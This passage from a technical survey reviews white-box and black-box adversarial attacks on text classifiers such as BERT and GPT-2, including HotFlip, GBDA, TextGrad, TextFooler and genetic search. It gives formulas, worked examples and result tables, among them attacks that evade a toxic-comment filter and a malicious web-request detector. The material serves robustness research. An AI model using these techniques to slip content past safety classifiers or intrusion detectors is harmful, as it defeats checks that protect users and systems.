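*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier approaches to getting around this. Some attacks optimised the vector freely and then took the nearest word, which introduced large errors. Others steered each step towards existing words, but the search was unstable because words are so sparse in the space.

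### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoid the problem by considering only real replacements and using the gradient to score them. If an attack replaces word $a$ at position $i$ with word $b$, the embedding at that position moves from $e_a$ to $e_b$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over that distance, gives

$$J(x') - J(x) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i.$$

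Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the item in use and 0 everywhere else. Replacing $a$ with $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

The model computes the embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by its embedding table, so by the chain rule the first derivative equals $e_b \cdot g_i$ and the second equals $e_a \cdot g_i$. Substituting these values gives the first formula.

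With the gradient and the embedding of "good" from above, two possible replacements score as follows:

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (1.2, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.16 + 0.05 = +0.21 |
| solid | (0.7, 0.6) | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.24 − 0.20 = −0.44 |

The attack would choose "fine". By this estimate, "solid" would make the classifier more confident in the correct answer.

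All of these scores come from one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Without gradients, an attacker would have to run the model once for each candidate swap. For a 43-word news item with 50 candidates per word, that means 2,150 runs to choose the first swap.

One swap is often not enough, so a greedy attack makes the best swap, recomputes the gradient and repeats. HotFlip can also use beam search, which keeps the $b$ best partly edited texts at every step, so a swap that doesn't rank first initially can still be part of the final result. The search scores a sequence of swaps by summing their estimated effects, each computed on the text after the earlier swaps. A search for $r$ swaps takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the effect of every possible swap exactly would take about $brL|V|$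 forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

### Many typos, few synonyms

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters. They tested it on AG News against a classifier that processes text character by character, using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a world news story as science and technology with 95% confidence. Paid annotators classified the edited texts almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.71% compared with 87.49%.

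Whole-word swaps can easily reverse a text's meaning, so they needed tighter rules. The old and new words had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. The attack could not replace function words such as "the" or swap one form of a word for another.

Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from movie reviews. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. They concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models. But the limit of two swaps partly explains the low number, since TextFooler changes about three words in a typical 20-word review sentence.

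Some of the 41 examples are good. In a negative review, the attack changed "good" to "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse", which should have made no difference. Others are poor despite the rules, such as "culkin infuses none of the charm", where the original had "exudes".

### When the linear estimate misleads

The gradient describes the loss close to the current word, but a swap jumps to another point in the space. The next term of the Taylor expansion shows what the estimate leaves out. With $d = e_b - e_a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives,

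$$J(x') - J(x) \approx d \cdot g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d.$$

Suppose that in the example above the second derivative along the first coordinate is −12 and the others are zero. For "fine", the extra term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-12) \times 0.2^2 = -0.24$. The estimate was a rise of 0.21, but the loss falls by 0.03. This term grows with the square of the distance, so the estimate is usually less reliable for distant words. Restricting swaps to close neighbours therefore makes the estimate more reliable and helps preserve meaning.

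Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured the effect of these errors by attacking a toxic-comment classifier with character changes. Their variant, HotFlip+, uses the gradient only to shortlist edits, then runs the model on each one. It needed an average of 3.2 changes per comment, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam width of 10, but each attack took almost three times as long. Greedy HotFlip needed 13.8 changes, so a wider beam compensates for many of the errors in the gradient estimate.

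The loss can be larger for words. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gave HotFlip and a greedy black-box search the same candidate words and let them change at most 25% of each text. The black-box search ranks the words by importance and tests the replacements on the model. Against BERT on the two-class version of SST, HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% of the texts and the black-box search on 87.8%. Against RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, the figures were 23.3% and 91.1%. The two attacks also choose positions differently, so the linear estimate may not account for the whole gap. Still, a white-box attack that relies on this estimate can make a model look far more robust than it is.

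### Gradients that only rank the words

TextFooler spends many of its queries deciding which words to replace first. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence drops, which takes one run per word. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, replaces this step with a gradient calculation. The importance of word $i$ is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient,

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1.$$

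One forward and one backward pass give this number for every word. The attack then replaces words one at a time in ranked order, as TextFooler does. Yoo and Qi's TextFooler attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds. When they changed only the ranking method, it took 8,760 seconds. A2T, which also uses a smaller sentence encoder, took 5,988 seconds.

This ranking uses the size of the gradient but ignores its direction, so, as *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out, it can't predict precisely what a swap will do. In the toy example, "good" has an importance of $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$. If "solid" is its only candidate, the attack starts with a word that it can't usefully change. Another word might have a gradient of only $(0.3, 0.2)$, for an importance of 0.5, but have a replacement that differs from it by $(1.0, 0.5)$. That swap would raise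 the estimated loss by 0.40, more than either option for "good".

This seems to matter little in practice. The same survey reports that an earlier comparison found gradient ranking about as effective as the other ranking methods, and that it required less computation.

Against BERT, A2T succeeded on 42.9% of the IMDB reviews and 20.9% of the MR sentences, while TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% and 91.6%. Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's low rates to the strict constraints they chose to improve the quality of the edits. Their second version, A2T-MLM, keeps the gradient ranking but takes its candidates from BERT's predictions instead of counter-fitted embeddings. Its success rate on IMDB was 76.6%, so changing the source of the candidates made a large difference.

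### Moving through the embedding space

The attacks so far use the gradient to choose among real words. Others let the embeddings move and then convert the result back to text. *SemAttack*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), adds a small shift $e^*$ to the embeddings and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert e^* \rVert_p + c \, g(x'),$$

where the first term keeps the shift small, $g$ measures how far the attack is from its goal, and $c$ sets the balance between them. After each step, the attack replaces each shifted vector with the nearest word from a list of allowed replacements. This is still rounding, but it can't produce a word from outside the list.

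The lists combine typos, WordNet synonyms and words whose BERT vectors are close to the original word's vector in context. These vectors differ by word sense, so "experienced" can become "encountered" when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective. In one Yelp review, replacing "experienced sales rep" with "skilled sales rep" changed BERT's prediction from the most negative class to the most positive.

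Wang and colleagues attacked BERT on a five-class version of Yelp, where it classified 70.6% of the unedited reviews correctly. SemAttack succeeded on 97.6% of the texts by changing 4.3% of the words, while HotFlip succeeded on 71.5% by changing 14.9%. With WordNet synonyms alone, SemAttack succeeded on 84.6%. Annotators chose between the true label and the attacker's target, which was usually the opposite extreme, and picked the true label for 93.9% of the edited reviews and 95.6% of the originals. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the broad sentiment, although choosing between the two extremes of a five-point scale is easy.

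### GBDA: a matrix of token probabilities

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, take the idea further. Their attack, GBDA, optimises the probability of every possible token at every position. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the attack keeps an $n \times V$ matrix $\Theta$ of adjustable scores. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

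$$\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{i,j})}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp(\Theta_{i,v})}.$$

Drawing one token from each row produces a text. At the start, every score in a row is 0 except the original token's, which is 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and a score of 15 gives it 99%. The attack then adjusts the scores until texts drawn from the matrix tend to fool the model.

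Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing event, so no gradient can pass through it. GBDA replaces the draw with an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. If one adds random numbers $g_{i,j}$ from the Gumbel distribution to the scores in a row and picks the largest total, each token wins with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it. The approximation keeps the random numbers but replaces "pick the largest" with another softmax:

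$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}.$$

The lower the temperature $T$, the closer the weights come to selecting a single token. If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the weight at $T = 1$ and more than 99.9% at $T = 0.1$.

The model then receives a weighted average of embeddings at each position, $\sum_j \tilde{\pi}_{i,j}\, e_j$. With 70% of the weight on "good" and 30% on "fine", the input is $(1.06, 0.17)$. This vector doesn't correspond to a word, but every step from $\Theta$ to the loss is now smooth, so ordinary gradient descent works.

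The quantity that GBDA minimises has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{margin}}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\left(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x, \tilde{\pi})\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random numbers.

The first part is the margin loss. Let $\phi_k$ be the model's raw score for class $k$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. Then

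$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max\left(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\right).$$

If the correct class scores 5, the best wrong class scores 2 and $\kappa$ is 3, the loss is 6. It reaches zero once a wrong class leads the correct one by at least 3. Increasing the lead further doesn't reduce this loss, so the attack can optimize the other two parts.

The second part penalises poor fluency. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, which is high when the tokens are unlikely given the ones before them.

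The third part penalises a change in meaning. It uses BERTScore, which compares contextual vectors, meaning vectors that depend on the surrounding text as well as the token. For each token of the original, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the edited text, then averages these similarities with more weight on rarer tokens:

$$R_{\text{BERT}}(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \max_j v_i \cdot v'_j.$$

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues run 100 steps with 10 random draws in each. They then draw up to 100 real texts from the finished matrix and stop at the first one the model gets wrong. The same matrix can supply texts for attacks on other models.

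### GBDA's results and its soft penalties

These are the results on 1,000 texts from each test set. The similarity is the cosine between the Universal Sentence Encoder's vectors for the original and edited texts:

| Test set | Victim model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| AG News | GPT-2 | 94.8% | 6.6% | 0.90 |
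| Yelp | BERT | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 |
| Yelp | GPT-2 | 97.8% | 2.9% | 0.94 |
| IMDB | BERT | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 |
| IMDB | GPT-2 | 93.8% | 7.6% | 0.98 |

On AG News, BERT-Attack reduced the same BERT classifier's accuracy to 10.6%, with a similarity of 0.63 between the original and altered texts, so GBDA did better on both measures. But GBDA's similarity of 0.82 is weak evidence that it preserved the meaning, since Chiang and Lee found that sentence encoders give comparable scores even to passages with random words put in.

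Published examples show that GBDA can change a text's meaning. One AG News item reported that the European Commission would approve "accession talks with Turkey". GBDA changed the Commission to the "eurozone Union" and Turkey to Barcelona, and GPT-2's answer changed from world news to business. The new text is fairly fluent, but it no longer reports the same event. In an example from MNLI, a test set for textual entailment, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, but many readers would also have changed their answer because the meaning was different.

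GBDA allows such edits because its constraints are soft penalties added to the total that the attack minimises, so a large enough reduction in another term can outweigh them. If $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is 20, a drop of 0.05 in BERTScore adds one point to the total. An edit that causes this drop still lowers the total if it reduces the margin loss by more than one point and leaves fluency unchanged. GBDA does not limit how many words may change or rule out particular swaps. A tester could discard bad texts at the sampling stage, but Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues checked only that the model's answer was wrong.

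The weights can therefore affect the result as much as the model does. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues chose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ from a range of 20 to 200. When Hou and colleagues reran GBDA on AG News, they set it to 200 because small values gave very poor texts. The attack succeeded on 70.3% of the texts, compared with about 97% inferred from the original figures. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but a success rate for GBDA is hard to interpret without knowing the weights used.

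A weighted average of embeddings may fool the model even when no real text drawn from the same probabilities does. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem in a related attack that produces misspellings. At each step they compute the margin loss twice, once on the average and once on the text made of the most probable tokens. GBDA relies on repeated draws instead. It also can't insert or delete tokens, because its matrix has a fixed number of rows.

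### TextGrad: gradient steps within hard limits

TextGrad, an attack by Hou and colleagues, adapts projected gradient descent to text. This standard attack on images takes a gradient step and then moves the result back to the nearest point within fixed limits.

For each position $i$, the variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attack replaces the token and 0 if it doesn't, and $u_{ij}$ is 1 if candidate $j$ is the replacement. The attack can change at most $k$ positions, so $\sum_i z_i \leq k$, and each changed position gets exactly one candidate, so $\sum_j u_{ij} = 1$. The candidates are BERT's predictions with the original word visible, after filters for part of speech, antonyms and function words.

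TextGrad lets all these variables take any value between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Draw 20 concrete texts according to the current probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of a margin loss and a fluency penalty for each text, and average the gradients.
3. Move the probabilities a step in the direction that lowers the total.
4. Project the result back onto the permitted region.

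Suppose that only one position may change and the step has left three positions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. The projection subtracts 0.25 from each and raises any negative value to zero. This gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1.

Because TextGrad samples in its first step, it computes its loss on real texts and avoids GBDA's problem with averages. After 20 steps, the attack draws 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the model. If none does, it starts again from a different point, up to ten times. On SST, removing the restarts lowered the success rate against BERT from 93.5% to 90.3%, and removing sampling as well lowered it to 78.3%.

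Hard limits on the candidates don't guarantee valid edits. Hou and colleagues took 100 SST sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE had succeeded and asked four people to label the edited versions as positive or negative. Their answers matched the original label only 43.5% of the time for TextGrad and 39.75% for BAE. Since there were only two labels, the annotators agreed with the classifier's supposedly wrong answer more often than with the original label. The sample is small, but it suggests that TextGrad's success rate of 93.5% greatly overstates how often it finds valid adversarial examples.

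### White-box and black-box attacks under the same rules

White-box attackers can also use any black-box attack, so the extra access never makes them weaker. To test whether gradients find more adversarial examples than queries do, an experiment must allow both attacks the same edits. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) warn in *Searching for a Search Method* that papers often change the permitted edits along with the search method, which makes it impossible to tell which change improved the success rate.

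In a black-box test on BERT, Wang and colleagues found that BERT-Attack succeeded more often than their own method, SemAttack. They attribute this to the size of the candidate sets, since BERT-Attack considers 48 words per position, some of them antonyms, while SemAttack considers about 12 on average.

Hou and colleagues' comparison with the greedy black-box search is much fairer, because both attacks use the same candidates and may change at most 25% of the text. These are the success rates against BERT. MNLI, RTE and QNLI are all tests of whether one text follows from or answers another:

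| Test set | HotFlip | Greedy black-box search | TextGrad without restarts | Full TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 56.1% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| MNLI | 54.4% | 88.2% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| RTE | 45.5% | 60.7% | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| QNLI | 48.1% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| AG News | 49.3% | 60.4% | 68.9% | 74.5% |

The full TextGrad attack beats the black-box search by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Restarts account for some of this advantage, and without them TextGrad falls behind on QNLI. On SST, its relative advantage is greatest when few words may change. With a limit of 5% of the words, it succeeded on 31.6% of the texts and the black-box search on 18.0%. With a limit of 30%, the figures were 95.8% and 90.1%. A likely reason is that TextGrad optimises positions and words together, and choosing the wrong position does more harm when only one or two swaps are available.

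Hou and colleagues write that TextGrad has a higher success rate than every other attack they tested, but their figures contain an exception. One of the black-box attacks uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier queries to choose the next ones. On AG News, it succeeded against BERT on 74.7% of the texts, marginally more than TextGrad, and its texts were more fluent, with a perplexity of 147 compared with 303. The two attacks used different candidates, so the comparison is weak evidence about gradients, but it does show that a white-box attack doesn't always give the worst case.

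Gradient attacks aren't always faster than attacks that only query the model. On SST, TextGrad took an average of 3.65 seconds per text and GBDA took 11.44, while the query-based TextFooler took 1.03. Each gradient step takes longer than a query, and both gradient attacks take many steps.

These methods are still the standard reference points. In their 2026 overview of white-box attacks, Liang and colleagues name HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad. A newer test, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WADBERT*, covers an unusual kind of text. Their BERT-based classifier sorts requests to websites into harmless and malicious ones, and they attacked it with A2T-MLM and four black-box methods on two sets of requests:

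| Attack | Success rate, first set | Success rate, second set | Tokens changed, first set | Queries, first set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 15.8% | 18.6% | 7.1% | 52.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 16.6% | 26.5% | 8.3% | 107.8 |
| BAE | 20.7% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 19.3 |
| CLARE | 24.5% | 31.3% | 36.8% | 21.4 |
| A2T-MLM | 35.1% | 36.3% | 10.8% | 6.9 |

The white-box attack did best on both sets. Luo, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because its gradient ranking finds the most influential words. Its low query count fits this explanation, although they caution that the count leaves out the gradient computations. However, the attacks also differ in their candidates and filters. In Yoo and Qi's tests on ordinary English, A2T-MLM beat BAE on IMDB (76.6% to 60.5%) but lost on MR (37.7% to 52.6%). With web requests, an edit can also break the request or disable the attack it carries, even when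 the similarity score is high.

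## Black-box attacks that use only the model's outputs

An attacker without access to gradients has to send edited texts to the victim model to find out which edits work. Testing every candidate edit at every position would take too many queries, so TextFooler first estimates which words most affect the model's prediction and starts with those.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, a score-based attack, begins by deleting each word in turn. Let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the text without word $i$, and let $F_k$ be the probability of class $k$. The importance of word $i$ is the fall in the probability of the correct class $y$:

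$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

If deleting word $i$ changes the prediction to another class $k$, Jin and colleagues add the rise in that class's probability, $F_k(x_{\setminus i}) - F_k(x)$, to the word's score. With two classes, this rise equals the fall in the original class's probability, so adding it doubles the score.

The attack then goes through the words from the most to the least important. It skips stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. At each remaining word it does the following:

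1. It collects candidates and discards those that fail the filters for part of speech and sentence similarity.
2. It sends the model one text for each candidate that is left.
3. If any candidate changes the predicted class, it keeps the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stops.
4. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability the most and moves on to the next word. If no candidate lowers the probability, the word stays as it was.

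The attack fails if it runs out of words to try. The search is greedy because it takes the best option at each word and never revisits it.

Suppose a sentiment model rates the review "A dull film with a weak script" as negative with a probability of 0.96. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.71 | 0.25 |
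| weak | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| script | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| a, with, a | 0.96 each | 0 |

The attack starts with "dull". Suppose three candidates pass the filters. "Tedious" leaves the probability at 0.93, "boring" at 0.90 and "drab" at 0.66. None of them changes the prediction, so the attack keeps "drab" and moves on to "weak". With "drab" in place, "feeble" gives 0.58, "flimsy" 0.44 and "frail" 0.31. Both "flimsy" and "frail" change the prediction to "positive". "Frail" lowers the probability further, but if the sentence encoder gives "flimsy" the higher similarity, TextFooler chooses "flimsy". The result is "A drab film with a flimsy script". The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates.

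### What TextFooler achieved in 2020

When TextFooler appeared at a conference in 2020, hardly anyone had attacked BERT, which was then among the strongest text classifiers. Jin and colleagues ran it on 1,000 texts from each test set, including one of long news articles labelled as real or fake:

| Test set | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
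| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The number of queries grows a little more slowly than the length of the text, so queries per word fall from about eight on MR to five on the fake-news set. BERT kept the most accuracy on fake news. Jin and colleagues found that the attack could easily make the model label a real article as fake, but that making it label a fake article as real was much harder.

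The TextFooler paper also tests whether the word ranking matters. When words were picked at random and the same share of each text was changed, BERT's after-attack accuracy was 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. So most of TextFooler's strength comes from choosing which words to change. A random attack could still succeed if it were allowed to change more words, which is how label-only attacks begin.

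### Ranking words by what a replacement can do

Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it, but TextFooler has to replace the word, and an important word may have no replacement that lowers the correct class's probability. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how PWWS, the WordNet attack by Ren and colleagues, accounts for this by ranking words by the product of two numbers. The first is the word's saliency, which is the fall in the correct class's probability when an "unknown word" symbol replaces it. The second is the fall when the word's best synonym replaces it. A word ranks high only if the model relies on it and one of its synonyms lowers that probability. The drawback is that PWWS has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first swap.

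TextFooler and PWWS both decide at the start what order to replace words in. Yang and colleagues object that the highest-ranked words aren't always the strongest combination. For example, replacing the first and second words on the list may fail where replacing the first and third would succeed. Their search starts with the single swap that most weakens the model's prediction, tests it together with each of the other swaps, keeps the best pair, and continues adding swaps this way.

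To test the order alone, they gave their search the same WordNet candidates as PWWS and let both attacks replace at most 20 words. Against an LSTM on IMDB, the success rate rose from 82.6% to 90.8%, and the average number of replaced words fell from 7.8 to 6.2. Against a convolutional network, the success rate rose from 82.0% to 85.8% on AG News, but only from 68.2% to 70.3% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted into ten topics.

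The flexible order requires more queries. In a 200-word review where every word has a synonym, the second round tests 199 pairs, the third tests 198 triples, and so on. Nineteen such rounds take up to 3,610 queries, while a fixed-order attack needs 19, one per round.

### Genetic search and particle swarms

Even a search that reconsiders the order keeps every swap it has made. If "drab" was a poor start, it can't return to "dull". The attack by Alzantot and colleagues avoids this by keeping many edited texts at once and improving them with a genetic search. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, summarise the general method in four steps:

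1. Create a population of candidate solutions, here edited versions of the text.
2. Score each one for fitness and select pairs of parents, giving the fitter ones a better chance.
3. Combine each pair into a child. For text, this means taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random.
4. Make a further random change to the child, called a mutation. Then repeat from step 2 with the new population.

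In a score-based attack that uses a genetic algorithm, a text's fitness is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class the attacker wants. If the parents are "A drab film with a weak script" and "A dull movie with a flimsy script", a child may be "A drab film with a flimsy script", which inherits "drab" and "flimsy" but not "movie". A word swap that lowers fitness can disappear from the population because the texts that contain it have fewer children.

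A particle swarm also works with many texts at once. Each text is a particle whose position is its choice of words. In every round, each particle moves towards its own best position so far and the best position found by any particle, by copying some of their words. Zang and colleagues used this method in a 2020 attack. In Yang and colleagues' tests against a convolutional network on IMDB, the swarm and TextFooler both succeeded on every text, but the swarm replaced an average of 3.4 words, compared with TextFooler's 8.0.

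The swarm attack may have needed fewer swaps than TextFooler because of its candidate words rather than its search method. It took candidates from HowNet, a database that tags words with basic units of meaning, while TextFooler took a word's neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings. HowNet tags "apple", for example, with "fruit" and "computer", and any word that shares a tag can become a candidate.

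### Comparing searches under the same constraints

The first comparison between greedy and genetic search had the same problem, because the two attacks differed in their constraints as well as their searches. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler, which uses greedy search, succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM and changed 5.1% of the words. They reported 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

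Morris and colleagues separated the two. They ran both searches against BERT on MR, first under TextFooler's constraints and then under those of TFAdjusted, its stricter version:

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
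| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Under equal constraints, the genetic search outperformed TextFooler in both the loose and strict settings, reversing the earlier ranking. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler had looked better because its constraints were more lenient. But the genetic search's advantage was small, and it used about 42 times as many queries as TextFooler under the loose constraints and 160 times as many under the strict ones.

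The 3.9-point margin between the two searches also calls for some caution. The same paper elsewhere reports a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler against BERT on MR, and its two figures for that attack differ by more than 3.9 points. Under the strict constraints, the searches differ by only about a dozen texts. The effect of the constraints is clear, since tightening them lowered each search's success rate by more than 80 points.

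A new search needs to be tested under the older attack's constraints, because changing the candidate words can raise the success rate more than changing the search does. On AG News, Yang and colleagues' new search order raised the success rate by 3.8 points with the candidates unchanged. Adding HowNet's words to the candidates raised it by another 7.0 points, to 92.8%.

A recent genetic attack runs into the same difficulty. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, which mutates a text by picking a random word other than a stop word. It uses word embeddings to estimate what would fit between the four words on either side, and of the nearest candidates it keeps the one that most damages the model's answer. They compared it with BAE and with the gradient-based attack A2T on BERT:

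| Test set and attack | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, GAversary | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| MR, BAE | 84.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| MR, A2T | 84.2% | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| AG News, GAversary | 95.1% | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |
| AG News, BAE | 95.1% | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| AG News, A2T | 95.1% | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |

GAversary did the most damage on both datasets. But unlike BAE and A2T, it has no constraint on part of speech or similarity, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from evolutionary search. A stricter filter would have rejected some of its edits, such as the change from "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece" in one review. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 60 in their description and 20 in their list of settings,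 which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

An attack's running time depends on more than the number of queries it sends. Against the small WordCNN model on MR, GAversary sent more queries than BAE but finished in 66 seconds, while BAE took 666. BAE has to run BERT to produce its candidates, which can take far longer than querying a small victim model.

### Finding important words with fewer queries

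Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, replace TextFooler's word-by-word ranking with a search by halves. Their method deletes the first half of the text, then the second half instead, and sees which deletion lowers the correct class's probability more. It splits that half again and continues until one word is left. Each split takes two queries, so finding a word in a text of $n$ words takes about

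$$2\log_2 n$$

queries. For 215 words this is between 15 and 16. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the method needed an average of 17.2 queries to find its first word and 57.0 to find ten, compared with 230.6 for deleting every word. The later words come cheaper because the method stores the probabilities it has already seen and can resume from any earlier split.

BinarySelect often picks a different word from the one that one-by-one deletion ranks first. In 583 of the 1,000 reviews, that top-ranked word was not among BinarySelect's first ten. This is likely because deleting half a review measures the joint effect of many words. Deleting a half with a dozen mild complaints can change the classifier's output more than deleting the half that contains the single most damaging word.

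Ghosh and Rusert built both methods into the same attack, with WordNet synonyms and a limit of 15 replaced words, and ran it against BERT:

| Test set | Queries, one by one | Queries, by halves | After-attack accuracy, one by one | After-attack accuracy, by halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| AG News | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |

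On Yelp, the attack used 32% fewer queries and became slightly weaker. On IMDB it became much weaker, and on the short AG News items it saved no queries. The savings also depend on the limit on replaced words. When Ghosh and Rusert removed that limit and attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, searching by halves took 526 queries, compared with 407 for deleting words one by one. An attack that has to replace many words ends up testing most words individually anyway, in addition to all the halves and quarters.

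*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines two ways of finding important words. The hybrid method splits the text into parts until a part is shorter than 10% of the original, then tests that part's words one by one. Another version splits the text into sentences first, so that a deletion doesn't cut a sentence in two. TextBugger, an older attack, also looks for important sentences before important words.

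Against DistilBERT on IMDB, the sentence version needed 362 queries per successful attack, 15% fewer than the 425 for one-by-one deletion. The success rates were 98% and 99%. Belde and colleagues claim a larger saving of up to 25.8%, but their example, a fall from 484 queries to 362, uses BinarySelect as the baseline. Savings also vary with the model attacked. For the language model GPT-2, the best version cut queries from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. For Llama 3, the sentence versions needed slightly more queries than one-by-one deletion, and the best of the other versions saved only 15 out of 430.

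### Attacks that see only the label

All the attacks so far depend on small changes in the classifier's output probabilities, which a service can easily hide. Label-only attacks don't need these probabilities. *TextDecepter* (2020) and the paper by Maheshwary and colleagues both describe themselves as the first work on such attacks against text classifiers, but *TextDecepter* appeared four months earlier.

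With labels alone, deleting words can't rank them, because the model calls the invented review "negative" whichever word is missing. Maheshwary and colleagues solve this by working backwards from a text that the model already gets wrong. Their attack has three stages:

1. It replaces random words with random candidates from their 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech. It stops when the label changes, or gives up once it has replaced 30% of the words.
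2. It tries putting each original word back by itself and notes which restorations leave the label wrong. It then restores those words one after another, starting with the one that gives the highest sentence similarity, and stops before a restoration that would bring back the correct label.
3. It runs a genetic search on what remains. Fitness is now the similarity to the original, and the search discards any text that the model classifies correctly.

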